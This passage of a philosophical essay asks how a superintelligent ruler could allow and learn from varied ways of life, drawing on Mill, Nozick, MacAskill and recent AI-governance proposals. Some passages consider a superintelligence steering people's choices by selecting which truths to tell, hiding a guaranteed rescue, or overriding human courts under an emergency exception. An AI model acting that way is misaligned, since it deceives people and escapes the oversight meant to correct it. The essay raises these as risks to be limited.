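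None of these studies asked a model to predict how people would judge a way of life they had not yet led. Researchers could test this with an existing panel by recording the model's forecasts for every member, waiting until some have a first child, join a religion or move to a farm, and comparing the forecasts with what those people say about their new lives. Accuracy may improve quickly, since newer models are stronger and both better information and specialised training have already raised it. But millions of people have already become parents, joined religions or moved to farms, so success in this test would not show how well the model could predict people's judgments of a way of life that nobody had tried.

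### How accurate a forecast would have to be

Even an imperfect forecast could replace many real trials. Return to life A, which yields 0.6, and life B, which has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 1.0 and otherwise yields 0.3. A real trial that settles the question is worth 0.08 per generation from then on. Suppose instead that a superintelligence forecasts whether B is the better life and is right nine times in ten either way. If society adopts B whenever the forecast is favourable, the gain per generation is

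0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048

The forecast provides 60 per cent of the benefit of a real trial without anyone having to try way of life B first. If it were less than 75 per cent accurate, acting on it would do more harm than good.

A small real trial can still be worthwhile after an unfavourable forecast, because B still has about a 2.7 per cent chance of being better. At a discount factor of 0.9, a trial with 1 per cent of the population is worth running as long as that chance is above about one in 1,200. The forecaster would have to be right about 997 times in 1,000 to bring the chance below that level. A superintelligence might be that accurate, but people would need some way to know. A forecaster that is wrong once in 300 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 900 in a row right, so people would need to see roughly 900 correct forecasts in a row to be reasonably confident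 that a forecaster was better than that. Those forecasts would also have to be about lives roughly as unfamiliar as B, and people would have to live those lives for anyone to check.

People can trust a forecast without a long record of similar cases if it comes from a well-tested theory. Astronomers have tested their theory of how planets and moons move so thoroughly that people trust their eclipse predictions in advance. If a superintelligence had an equally good theory of human lives, it would need far fewer trials to earn the same trust. But its theory would also have to predict how living a certain way changes people's judgment of what is good, as it changed Mill's, and people can test that part only against the judgments of those who have been through such a change.

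## Who bears the cost when a way of life turns out badly?

If we can test a theory of an unfamiliar life only by having people live it, some of those people will have bad lives. In the comparison of lives A and B, the calculation can favour trying B on 1 per cent of the population even when B is very unlikely to be better. In a world of eight billion, that puts 80 million people in a life that will almost certainly yield 0.3 instead of 0.6. The calculation adds up gains and losses but ignores how they are distributed among people.

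Most governments couldn't prevent all these bad lives if they tried. A sovereign superintelligence often could, so if it expects a commune to fail and lets it go ahead purely to see what happens, it is using the members for other people's benefit.

### Adults who choose the risk

Under Mill's harm principle, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. It may argue with him for his own good, but not compel him. The principle also protects what people do together if everyone involved gives "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", so ten consenting adults may found a commune that their neighbours think foolish.

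This gives a ruler a reason, unrelated to evidence, to allow the commune. One way to tell whether a ruler is using people is to ask whether it would still let them go ahead if nobody could learn from the result. A ruler who follows the harm principle would. It can then learn from a failure much as doctors learn from climbers' injuries without having sent anyone up the mountain. So the argument from knowledge is incomplete without the argument for liberty, because it shows why everyone else gains when people live differently but not that the arrangement is fair to those who lose.

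Consent doesn't count if people have been deceived, so the ruler also has to warn them. Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others should tell him so and let him decide. A superintelligence that forecasts trouble for a commune should tell the applicants, even if half of them withdraw and the trial becomes less informative.

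Two of Mill's reasons for leaving such decisions to the individual are weaker against a superintelligence. He argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. A superintelligence might know people better than they know themselves and make fewer mistakes. Mill also excluded children from his principle, along with whole societies he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it improved them. A superintelligence could regard all of humanity as backward. But Mill's test was whether people could improve through free discussion, and adults who can understand a warning and argue about it pass that test however intelligent their ruler is.

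### Children, and adults who can't leave

A child born in a commune hasn't consented to living there, but no child consents to a conventional upbringing either, so consent can't be the test of whether an upbringing is acceptable. Mill complained that people treat children as if they were part of their parents, and he called it a crime to have a child without giving it at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. His proposals for education suggest a better test, which is whether the child will have some chance of leaving later. Parents could choose any school, and he wanted many kinds to compete, but every child would sit public examinations that covered only matters of fact on disputed subjects. A child in an unusual community would then learn enough about other views to have that chance.

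A planner who cared only about evidence would be tempted to go further, because children are unusually informative. They don't volunteer for a way of life, as in the kibbutz children's houses, so studying them avoids the bias of studying only people who wanted to join. Adults who can't leave are similarly informative, because a survey of them doesn't miss people who have left. Treating either group fairly means giving up some of this knowledge.

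Mill's hardest case was the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert and practised polygamy. He thought polygamy chained half the community, but he opposed using force against it, provided that dissatisfied people were free to leave. A wife with children and no money, however, could hardly cross a desert alone. Mill said the wives had married as voluntarily as other women did, but also that society taught women to think marriage was the one thing they needed. This makes the wives' acceptance of polygamy look like an adaptive preference. He added that outsiders should stay out unless the sufferers asked for help, but people who cannot leave may also be unable to ask.

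Irreversible choices raise a related problem. Mill thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. A voluntary choice, he argued, is evidence that the chooser finds a life desirable or at least bearable. The slave gives up all later choices, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that he finds the life bearable. The choice is therefore bad for him and useless as a continuing experiment. Humboldt went further, wanting all personal commitments to expire after a limited time. Mill replied that other people, especially children, may have come to depend on a promise, though he thought this should make little difference to the legal right to leave a marriage.

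The value of exit shows up clearly in the arithmetic. Let p be the chance that B is the better life. A person who must stay in B for good benefits on average only if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.3 > 0.6

which requires p to be above 43 per cent. Now suppose that she lives for ten periods, that the first one shows her how good B is, and that she can then go back to A. Trying B is good for her on average if

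9 × 0.4 × p > 0.3 − 0.7 × p

or whenever p is above about 7 per cent. With a real chance to leave, many trials that would otherwise sacrifice her become reasonable risks for her own sake.

### Doing something wrong to find out

The harm principle confines experiments to people who accept the risk. In *Moral Experiments*, a draft paper, Popper and Hänni (2023) argue that people should sometimes risk wronging others, because acting is one way to learn what is wrong. In their example, Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unfortunate dress. The friend would usually lie but this time tells the truth. Alice is a little hurt, thanks the friend and changes clothes. The friend expected all of this, but did not expect that telling the truth would stop feeling wrong. An action can therefore change someone's moral beliefs even when the facts turn out as expected.

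Popper and Hänni distinguish such moral experiments from experiments in living, which they think mostly test facts, such as which profession makes a certain kind of person happy. Many ways of life test both facts and moral views. In a commune where everyone must always be honest, members would learn whether honesty makes them happier and whether it is sometimes cruel.

One reason not to rely on imagined cases is that people feel little pressure to get the answer right. Popper and Hänni point out that someone thinking about a runaway trolley can stop at any time without anyone dying, and can easily give whichever answer makes her look good. They cite a 2018 experiment in which participants believed they could spare five mice an electric shock by shocking a different mouse. Participants were more willing to do this than people were in an imaginary version. This shows that real and imagined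 judgments differ, but not that the real ones are better. A stronger reason is that people build imaginary cases out of ideas they already have. A real case may lead someone who had thought only about justice to notice mercy too. A woman who interrupts a meeting to criticise her boss may understand only afterwards whether she was brave or arrogant.

An experimenter can learn a lot about whether an act is wrong only if there is a serious chance that it is, and if it is, she does wrong by running the experiment. Popper and Hänni call this a "local wrong", meaning an act that would be wrong if nobody learned anything from it. They think the information can often justify the act overall. But if Alice's friend were about to die, and nobody else would ever hear what had happened, the friend should not experiment.

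Moral information is therefore worth more when it comes early. Popper and Hänni imagine someone with 10,000 days to live who doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong and decides each day by tossing a coin. On day T she can take a class in butchering a chicken that will settle the question for her. Suppose that choosing correctly makes each day 100 units better. She would have chosen correctly half the time anyway, so the class is worth

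50 × (10,000 − T)

(The draft's figure of 100 per day doesn't account for the coin flips that are right by chance.) The class is worth nearly half a million units to the student at the start of her life and almost nothing at the end. The formula compares this value with what she gives up. It leaves out the chicken, which loses much more if animals matter.

Popper and Hänni also argue that moral experiments are a public good. Using the knowledge leaves no less of it for others, and it is usually hard to keep people from learning it. Most of the benefit therefore goes to people who took no risk, so too few people experiment, and the same is true of experiments in living. A woman who can leave B after a tenth of her life should try it for her own sake only if its chance of being better is above 7 per cent. Society as a whole, at a discount factor of 0.9, gains from a small trial even when that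 chance is one in 1,200. If the chance is 1 per cent, trying B would lower her lifetime average by about 0.026. If one volunteer in every hundred people is enough to settle the question, each later generation of a hundred would gain 0.4 between them, which is much more than they would need to compensate her.

Popper and Hänni want society to share the burden by punishing moral pioneers more lightly, especially in new fields such as gene editing, and by sponsoring clubs where people can practise leadership. Lighter punishment helps the experimenter but not the people she wrongs, so compensating them would fit the argument better. Popper and Hänni set one limit, which is that information is not worth a higher risk of human extinction, so they favour experimenting with AI early, before the stakes get that high.

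### Can information justify a wrong?

Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in order to treat others better later. Popper and Hänni reply that someone who refuses to experiment will do more harm in future through ignorance, and that allowing oneself to do harm is often worse than simply doing it. This reply does not address the victim's complaint. If Alice's friend humiliates her and is kinder to Bridget ten years later as a result, Alice is no better off, even if the friend's moral record improves.

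Popper and Hänni's other reply is more convincing. People can learn without choosing to wrong anyone by taking on an unfamiliar role, such as running a local club, where they will make mistakes while trying to do the right thing. Popper and Hänni admit that deciding to take the role makes mistakes more likely. But the club's members know they have a new leader and can quit, which makes the risk much easier to defend.

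A sovereign cannot avoid affecting people, because it plans their schools and towns. If it stops learning, it may plan them badly for centuries. That gives it a strong reason to gather evidence, but does not justify assigning anyone to a life it expects to be bad. It can learn from people who choose unusual lives for their own reasons, and pay volunteers when too few people do.

### What the neighbours may do

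People who see an experiment in living go wrong will want to step in. In *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, Swan (2007) imagines a small town where John takes up a practice that most people consider immoral, though it harms nobody else. Some townspeople want to gather outside his house and bang pots and pans. Others want everyone to shun him until he stops. A few plan to reason with him individually, and the rest will avoid him and advise their friends to do the same.

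On Swan's reading, Mill would forbid the first two plans as coercion and permit the others. But if enough people avoid John separately, he ends up as isolated as if they had organised it. Swan concludes that the test is whether people respect John's control over his own decisions, not how they affect him. A neighbour who argues honestly respects that control even if John gives in just to be left alone, whereas one who lies to him does not, even if John sees through the lie.

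That may be the right test of blame, but anyone trying to learn from John's experiment also has to consider the effect. If he gives up because he is lonely, the town learns about loneliness but very little about the practice. It would learn more if he could easily find company elsewhere.

Swan's test is also hard to apply to a superintelligence. An ordinary neighbour has to guess which arguments will persuade John, but a superintelligence might know what he would do after hearing any set of true statements, so it could determine his decision by choosing which truths to mention. To leave the decision with him, it would have to tell him the main considerations on both sides, including those that might lead him to a choice it thinks mistaken.

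### Stephen's objection

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill's whole approach in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), objecting that variety has no worth apart from the worth of what people try. On this view, a village becomes more varied but no better when one family takes up opium. He likewise wrote that nobody can call liberty good or bad in general, and compared it to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he wanted to weigh freedom against compulsion case by case and thought most people would drift into idleness without moral discipline. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was mostly unflattering in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, but he agreed that Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill's absolute rules.

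A follower of Mill can accept that variety has no worth in itself and still defend trying new ways of life, because nobody knows the worth of a life that nobody has tried. Trying life B can be worthwhile even though its average yield is lower than A's. Stephen wanted each case to be decided by experience, which somebody has to supply. Mill also thought that the right life differs from person to person, as The Victorian Web explains, so a life that suits few people may still be worth keeping.

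This reply doesn't cover the opium case, because after opium has ruined a thousand families, people learn little from the next. Mill answers that bad examples are useful warnings because they show the painful consequences, and that no public has ever limited its bans to what universal experience condemns. The first answer comes close to treating ruined people as teaching material. The second depends on human incompetence, and a superintelligence might be able to keep its bans within that limit. When a practice's results are already well known, the case for tolerating it rests almost entirely on adults' claim to run their own lives.

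### Guaranteed rescue

A superintelligence could greatly reduce the harm done when a way of life fails. It could promise a home, an income and medical care to anyone who leaves a commune, and notice trouble early. If a person could discover that B was bad after a hundredth of her life instead of a tenth, she would gain on average from trying B as long as the chance of it turning out well was above about 0.7 per cent.

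The guarantee also changes the experiment. A commune whose members can always go home to a comfortable flat may quarrel less about money but find it harder to keep people through a bad winter. Often this doesn't matter, because later members would have the same guarantee. It matters more when what is good about a way of life depends on commitment or shared danger, as it may for a fishing crew who must trust one another at sea. The superintelligence could keep the rescue secret so that people acted as if they were in danger, but then they would be consenting under a deception. It would be better to let adults give up some forms of help for a fixed time, as sailors do on a long voyage.

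Rescuing people too early can also end an experiment before anyone learns from it. Suppose a machine had noticed Mill's misery in the autumn of 1826 and cured it within a day. It would have spared him a terrible winter, but he might have gone on believing his father's theory. The machine should have offered the cure, explained what he might lose by taking it, and left the choice to him. If despair had put his life in danger, the case for stepping in would have been much stronger. Mill's own rule about the bridge makes an exception for people in no state to reflect.

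### When to stop a trial, and when to act on it

Participants should be able to leave, however valuable their results would have been. The members should agree at the start how long the trial will run and what will count as failure, because founders are good at explaining failure away afterwards, as Owen did at New Harmony. If an unforeseen harm appears, the original consent doesn't cover it, so someone has to tell the members and ask for their consent again. Outsiders should step in sooner when the harm falls on children, who never agreed to the risk.

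Stopping at the first bad sign can do harm too, because early judgments can be wrong and people may permanently abandon the better way of life. Adults may reasonably decide to wait, but nobody should make them wait for the sake of better statistics. Once no likely result would change what anyone does, gathering evidence is no longer a reason to recruit people or pay them to stay, though members who like the life can carry on.

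The amount of evidence people need depends on what they plan to do with it. The kibbutz study of 48 infants was enough to justify telling parents about the risk and letting them keep their children at home at night, but it was too small to justify banning children's houses everywhere. Moving a whole population into B would need far stronger evidence than offering B to anyone who wants it, because a mistake would hurt people who never volunteered, and nobody would still be living A to provide the comparison that could reveal it.

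## How could a superintelligence preserve variety and learn from it?

A ruler that wants people to go on living in different ways has to decide who may start a new community, who may leave one, and who judges how it went. The philosopher Robert Nozick took up these questions in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses, Henry Ford and the Buddha all living in any one utopia ever described in detail. He thought no single society could be best for all of them, so a utopia would have to consist of many communities. People could found any kind they liked and leave any they disliked, but nobody could force others to join. Nozick called this arrangement a framework for utopia.

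### Filtering instead of designing

Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everyone, people would still have to find out which one. They could try to work out the best design in advance and build everything on that model, which Nozick compares to cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time. Or they could use a filter, which starts with many attempts and removes the ones that fail. People can build a filter without knowing what a good society looks like, as long as they know some of the things to avoid.

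In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by living in them and leaving or changing the ones they find defective. Nozick expected new communities to improve, since founders would learn from those that survived and members would become harder to please. People could also retry a failed idea if conditions had changed and someone had kept a record of it. He insisted that "all ideas must be tried out (and not merely simulated on a computer)". A superintelligence that forecasts well would weaken that claim, though least for the unfamiliar ways of life that are hardest to forecast.

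The framework is the real-world version of a thought experiment. Each person imagines a world to live in, and everyone in that world may leave for one of their own imagining. No tyrant could keep any subjects, because they would all be better off in the same world without him. Nozick's term for a world that people may not leave is an "east-berlin". He admits that real life differs. People can't create companions by imagining them, so a community may never find enough members. Communities interfere with one another, and it costs money to find out about them and to move. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

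Ignorance can reverse the filter's result. Take two communities, one better than the other, and let a be the share of people in the better one who leave for the worse one each year, and b the share who move the other way. In the long run, the share of people living in the better community is

b / (a + b)

If 2 per cent of people in the better of two communities leave for the other each year, and 10 per cent leave the worse one for the better, 83 per cent of people end up in the better one. If the worse community then hides the outside world from its members, so that only 1 per cent of them leave each year, the better one ends up with a third of the people. An observer who judged the two by their size would wrongly conclude that the worse community was better.

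The filter therefore works only if people know about other communities and can afford to move to them. Nozick agrees that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even if their parents would prefer to keep some of them hidden, such as a sexually free community. But he equates the framework with a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does not redistribute wealth. A member with no money would have the right to leave but might be unable to pay for the move.

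Well-informed exit would not fully solve the problem, because a community can also grow by having many children or recruiting hard. Suppose two communities start with 1,000 members each. Life is better in the first, but the first grows by 1 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent. After a century, the second is about nineteen times as large as the first. The Shakers are an extreme case of the opposite problem, because they gave up sex and so could not grow by having children.

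A community can also attract people with what looks good from outside, then keep them because they would lose their friends if they left. Nozick saw that it is much harsher to tell someone who has spent half a lifetime in a place "If you don't like it here, leave" than to tell a newcomer "don't join." He suggested that members could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the community later changed its character. For Nozick, the purpose of building utopias is to create communities that people will choose to live in, so a popular community has succeeded almost by definition. But someone who wants to know which lives are good should treat its popularity as one piece of evidence.

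### Open enough to learn, closed enough to differ

Advanced AI could spread a culture much faster than before, or block outside influences much more completely. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, asks whether a world of many communities could survive either development. Ramsahoye starts from Robin Hanson's essay *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020). The garden is the life inside a utopia, the world is the larger order around it, and the wall is how it deals with outsiders. Hanson thinks that each utopia will mostly have to learn for itself how to tend its garden, but that utopias with very different gardens could use similar walls.

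Ramsahoye turns this into two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its values and practices as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. High and low values of each give four outcomes:

| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Communities stay distinct, and people move between them and learn from them | Communities stay distinct but trap their members |
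| **Low integrity** | One culture absorbs all the others | Communities lose their identity, and nothing from outside revives them |

Ramsahoye hopes for only the first outcome. One culture could absorb all the others without conquest, either because it spreads best or because everyone comes to like the same vision of a good society. Even a blend that every existing culture accepted would leave out values that nobody holds yet.

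Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the part of the analysis on the "symmetry problem", argues that defences against one danger create the other. A community that closes its borders and filters its news may avoid absorption, but it also traps its members, silences dissenters and misses what its neighbours learn. Without those defences, it may be absorbed.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that two communities differ in some practice, and that each year each moves a fraction m of the way towards the other. After t years, the remaining share of the original gap is

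(1 − 2m)ᵗ

At an m of 1 per cent, 36 per cent of the gap is left after fifty years. At 10 per cent, almost nothing is left. But communities also invent new practices. If inventions push the gap in a random direction by a typical amount s each year, its typical size settles at

s / √(1 − (1 − 2m)²)

which is about 5s at an m of 1 per cent and 1.7s at 10 per cent. So greater openness reduces variety but does not end it as long as people keep inventing. With no contact at all, the two communities drift further and further apart and learn nothing from each other.

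The model assumes that communities copy each other blindly. If they copied only what worked, they could share their discoveries and remain different in other ways. Aggarwal likewise thinks everything depends on whether communities can defend themselves selectively and considers this an open empirical question.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating permeability as one thing. A monastery can let any monk leave while admitting very few newcomers, and it can publish an honest account of its life while keeping advertising out. Since learning mainly requires that people can leave and reports can circulate, while a takeover mainly works through mass persuasion or many new arrivals, a community could keep the first two channels open and restrict the others. Some of the trade-off would remain, because an honest report of a more attractive life is persuasive, and members who never hear persuasive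 outsiders haven't really chosen to stay.

High integrity can also be bad. Ramsahoye imagines states that one day manufacture citizens whose values match the state's from the start, so nobody ever wants to leave. Their contentment would be almost no evidence that the life was good. Ramsahoye also describes a scenario called "perpetual pluralism", in which many cultures survive indefinitely but nobody uses the results to improve any of them.

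Ramsahoye would contain cultures with universalist or expansionist tendencies and, if defences against them failed, exclude them from the arrangement or even eliminate them. Nozick instead distinguishes imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, from missionary utopians, who would only persuade them, and he welcomes the missionaries. His approach is better for learning, because Mill's argument depends on rare successes spreading, and people who have found a better way to live usually want to tell others. But the distinction between force and persuasion will be harder to maintain if AI makes persuasion so effective that people can't resist it.

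### What the proposals would have an AI do

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill proposes a "morally exploratory" world as an answer to value lock-in. A review in Prospect describes it as a society that values moral exploration and lets opinions compete, instead of committing entirely to one morality. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, it requires humanity to keep its options open as far as possible. MacAskill favours political experiments and free speech. In passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, he also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

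He combines this with a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be before it does anything irreversible. He thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this. But he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that what the best moral arguments support has only a weak influence on what people believe. Hanson likewise doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much. If they are right, a long reflection consisting mostly of argument might achieve little. The history of emancipation suggests that people also change their views after seeing how others live under new arrangements, so the reflection would need experiments in living as well as argument.

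Forethought's *Viatopia*, a January 2026 essay by MacAskill, proposes a more general goal. He defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground even though they don't know where they will end up going. He rejects designing an ideal society because past utopias look awful to later generations. He thinks solving the most urgent problems one by one also gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, open options, and deliberation in which better arguments win over time.

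In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he would like an AI that helps people with moral dilemmas reflect on their own values, without pressing a particular moral theory. It could still have a broad and uncontroversial vision of good outcomes. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an AI with no vision of the good might be safest, since it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but was unsure that it works, partly because an AI without goals might pick up worse ones in training.

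A summary of the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports that he compared viatopia to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which set a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. The summary lists open questions about who should hold power and when and how to make the major decisions. MacAskill has left the concrete design to later essays. A design that keeps options open would have to include people who still practise different ways of life, because unwritten skills are lost when the people who have them die.

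Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues are more specific about institutions in *Positive Alignment* (2026). Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they think any central attempt to define flourishing would end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They therefore propose a "polycentric" system with many legitimate centres of oversight. Developers would supply AI models that are easy to steer, and each community would add its own layer of values. Members could copy and change that layer, or switch to another.

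In this system, assemblies chosen by lot would set out a group's disagreements without forcing a consensus. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Auditors would check whether an AI upheld the values in its layer, and arbitrators would look for compromises between AIs that served different values. The AI would admit uncertainty, point out trade-offs and invite people to reflect. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humankind would want, *Positive Alignment* does not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge on a coherent endpoint.

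This would protect variety better than one assistant with one set of values, but it could leave people less informed when they decide whether to leave a community. A sect could choose an assistant that never mentions life outside, and an auditor checking that it upheld the sect's values would find nothing wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, what standard to use for measuring success, and when an AI may resist a person's wishes for their long-term good. They are also writing about a world with many developers and communities. Under a sovereign superintelligence, every layer might run on the same system, which could decide which layers to permit.

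### What a working arrangement needs

People first need a way to found communities. Ramsahoye points out that existing states own nearly all the land, and sees charter cities (new cities with their own laws) as the closest thing to a right to start afresh. A superintelligence could offer land and start-up money to any group of about 200 willing adults. Nozick would leave people free to stagnate, though he remarks in a footnote that a society might get more innovation by taxing those who don't experiment. Paying those who do experiment seems kinder, and it is fair because most of the benefit of an experiment goes to other people. New communities also need clinics and transport roughly as good as everyone else's, or differences in their results will mostly reflect their budgets.

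Members then need to be able to leave, and the way a society pays for this affects which communities survive. A kibbutz member, as before, leaves when her earnings outside would beat her equal share plus what she would forfeit, or w > s + k. If the law let every leaver take a full share of the common property, k would fall to zero, and communities that share equally would lose their best-paid workers first. A guaranteed minimum living standard outside, f, would do less damage. A member would then leave if

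max(w, f) > s + k

Nothing changes for an engineer who could already earn more than f. A laundry worker who is miserable in the kibbutz could now afford to leave, even if she would be somewhat poorer. Someone from outside should also be able to talk to each member in private. Nozick raises the harder case of a member whose community paid for her training on the agreement that she would use it there. A court could let the community recover part of the cost from her later earnings, but not let it keep her there until she had paid.

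Communities need protection from one another and from the superintelligence. An invasion, or a neighbour buying all the surrounding land, would be fairly easy to spot. The scholarships and railways that emptied the herders' valley would be harder to object to, because each helped somebody. To protect the herders, the system would have to keep a school and a clinic in the valley even when spending the same money in town would raise its score more. It could limit the cost by protecting only a few valleys.

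Record-keepers should report results separately, follow the people who left, and judge each community by more than one standard. One group of assessors might measure how happy the members are, another whether they got what they came for, and a third how they do on a list of goods such as health and friendship. The community should add its own account of what it was trying to achieve. Diaries and interviews are worth keeping along with the scores, because later readers may have questions nobody thought to ask at the time. Some communities will refuse to take part. A silent religious order might reasonably not want assessors in the building, and record-keepers would then have to rely on accounts from people who leave.

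The superintelligence also has to let the results change its own model of flourishing. The public can already influence the values of AI on a small scale. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its document on how its models should behave, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. In another project, about 1,000 people drafted principles that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used to train a model, which then showed less social bias. But these projects collect opinions that people already hold, while an experiment in living can lead people to a judgment that nobody held before it began.

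One way to use such judgments would be to look for patterns in the model's errors. For each community j, let Mⱼ be the model's score for life there, out of ten, and Jⱼ the average rating from people who have lived both there and elsewhere and were free to choose either. The gap is

Dⱼ = Jⱼ − Mⱼ

One large gap proves little, because the raters may be unusual or their preferences may have adapted to what was available. But if D is about 4 in twenty religious communities that have little contact with one another, and close to zero in similar secular ones, the model is probably missing something that religious communities provide. The system should investigate, and until it has an answer, it should stop using its low scores as a reason to move people out of those communities.

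If testimony can change the model, every community has a reason to coach its witnesses. Independent interviewers would help, and so would giving extra weight to people who have nothing to gain. The system should also publish each version of its model, as Laukkonen and colleagues recommend for the documents that govern AI behaviour, so that people can spot a bad change and reverse it. Revising the model more slowly would make it harder for any one group to capture the process, but people would live with mistakes for longer.

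### The curator problem

All this helps only with communities that exist. The curator problem is that a system choosing which experiments to allow will screen out those whose value its model doesn't capture, and because those experiments never happen, no result can show that it was wrong. For example, if the model leaves out religious fellowship, the system will judge a proposed convent only by its poverty, early rising and obedience.

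Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, raises a form of this problem against MacAskill, who hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious people too. A curator that favoured exploratory communities would exclude many traditional religions, which would offend people and lose evidence. A community that never wanted to experiment may have kept something good that the experimenters gave up.

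The curator's record would look excellent even if it rejected half of the best proposals. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals and has land for 50. Twenty of the proposed communities would be better than any existing way of life. Using its model, the curator can recognise what is good about ten of these, but it gives the other ten low scores. It picks the 50 highest-scoring proposals, which include the ten it recognised. A fifth of its choices turn out to be improvements, and nobody learns that the ten it rejected would have been improvements too. Ramsahoye notes that an attempt to govern cultures can fail by excluding good ones or by including bad ones. The curator's records would show only the bad ones it let in.

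Allowing new communities by default would reduce the problem. Founders would not need anyone's approval, and the system could stop a community only by showing that it harmed outsiders or children, deceived its members or kept them from leaving. The drawback is that the system would have to let adults start communities that it expects to go badly. It could warn them, but if most people follow its advice, its warnings might still prevent many of these communities from forming. Its model could also affect what it counts as harm, since one observer might see a vow of obedience as a serious commitment and another might see it as coercion.

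When land or money is scarce, someone has to choose among the applicants even if all of them have permission. Choosing some at random can include good proposals that the model misses. In the example, suppose that the curator fills 40 places by score, including the ten good proposals it can recognise, and fills the last ten places by lot from the remaining 960 proposals. The draw has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one good proposal that the model can't recognise. Over twenty such rounds, with new proposals each time, the chance is about 88 per cent.

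About 99 in 100 of the communities drawn by lot would be no better than existing ways of life, and some would be much worse, though their members would be volunteers who believed in the idea. The lottery also depends on the independent records, because it would be useless if the system scored the results with the same faulty model. And it can draw only from what people propose. If everyone has grown up with one adviser, they may never think of the most valuable experiments.

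Limits on the AI's authority go further. Human courts could decide what counts as harm, with the AI supplying evidence, and a separate body could hold the land and the start-up money. The courts and this body would make mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid. A court might, for example, leave children in an abusive community because it didn't believe the AI's accurate warning. The limits could allow an exception for emergencies, but an AI that decides for itself what counts as an emergency could use the exception against any community it disliked.

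Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and adjust them after seeing how the others did. Applied to AI, this would mean giving some regions a system with a different model of flourishing, or none at all. A good way of life that one system had screened out might then appear under another. Some regions would be worse governed as a result, and their residents would need to be free to move. The systems would also need to be substantially different, since copies of the same AI would probably overlook the same things. And if one superintelligence could override all the regional arrangements, they would last only as long as it valued them.
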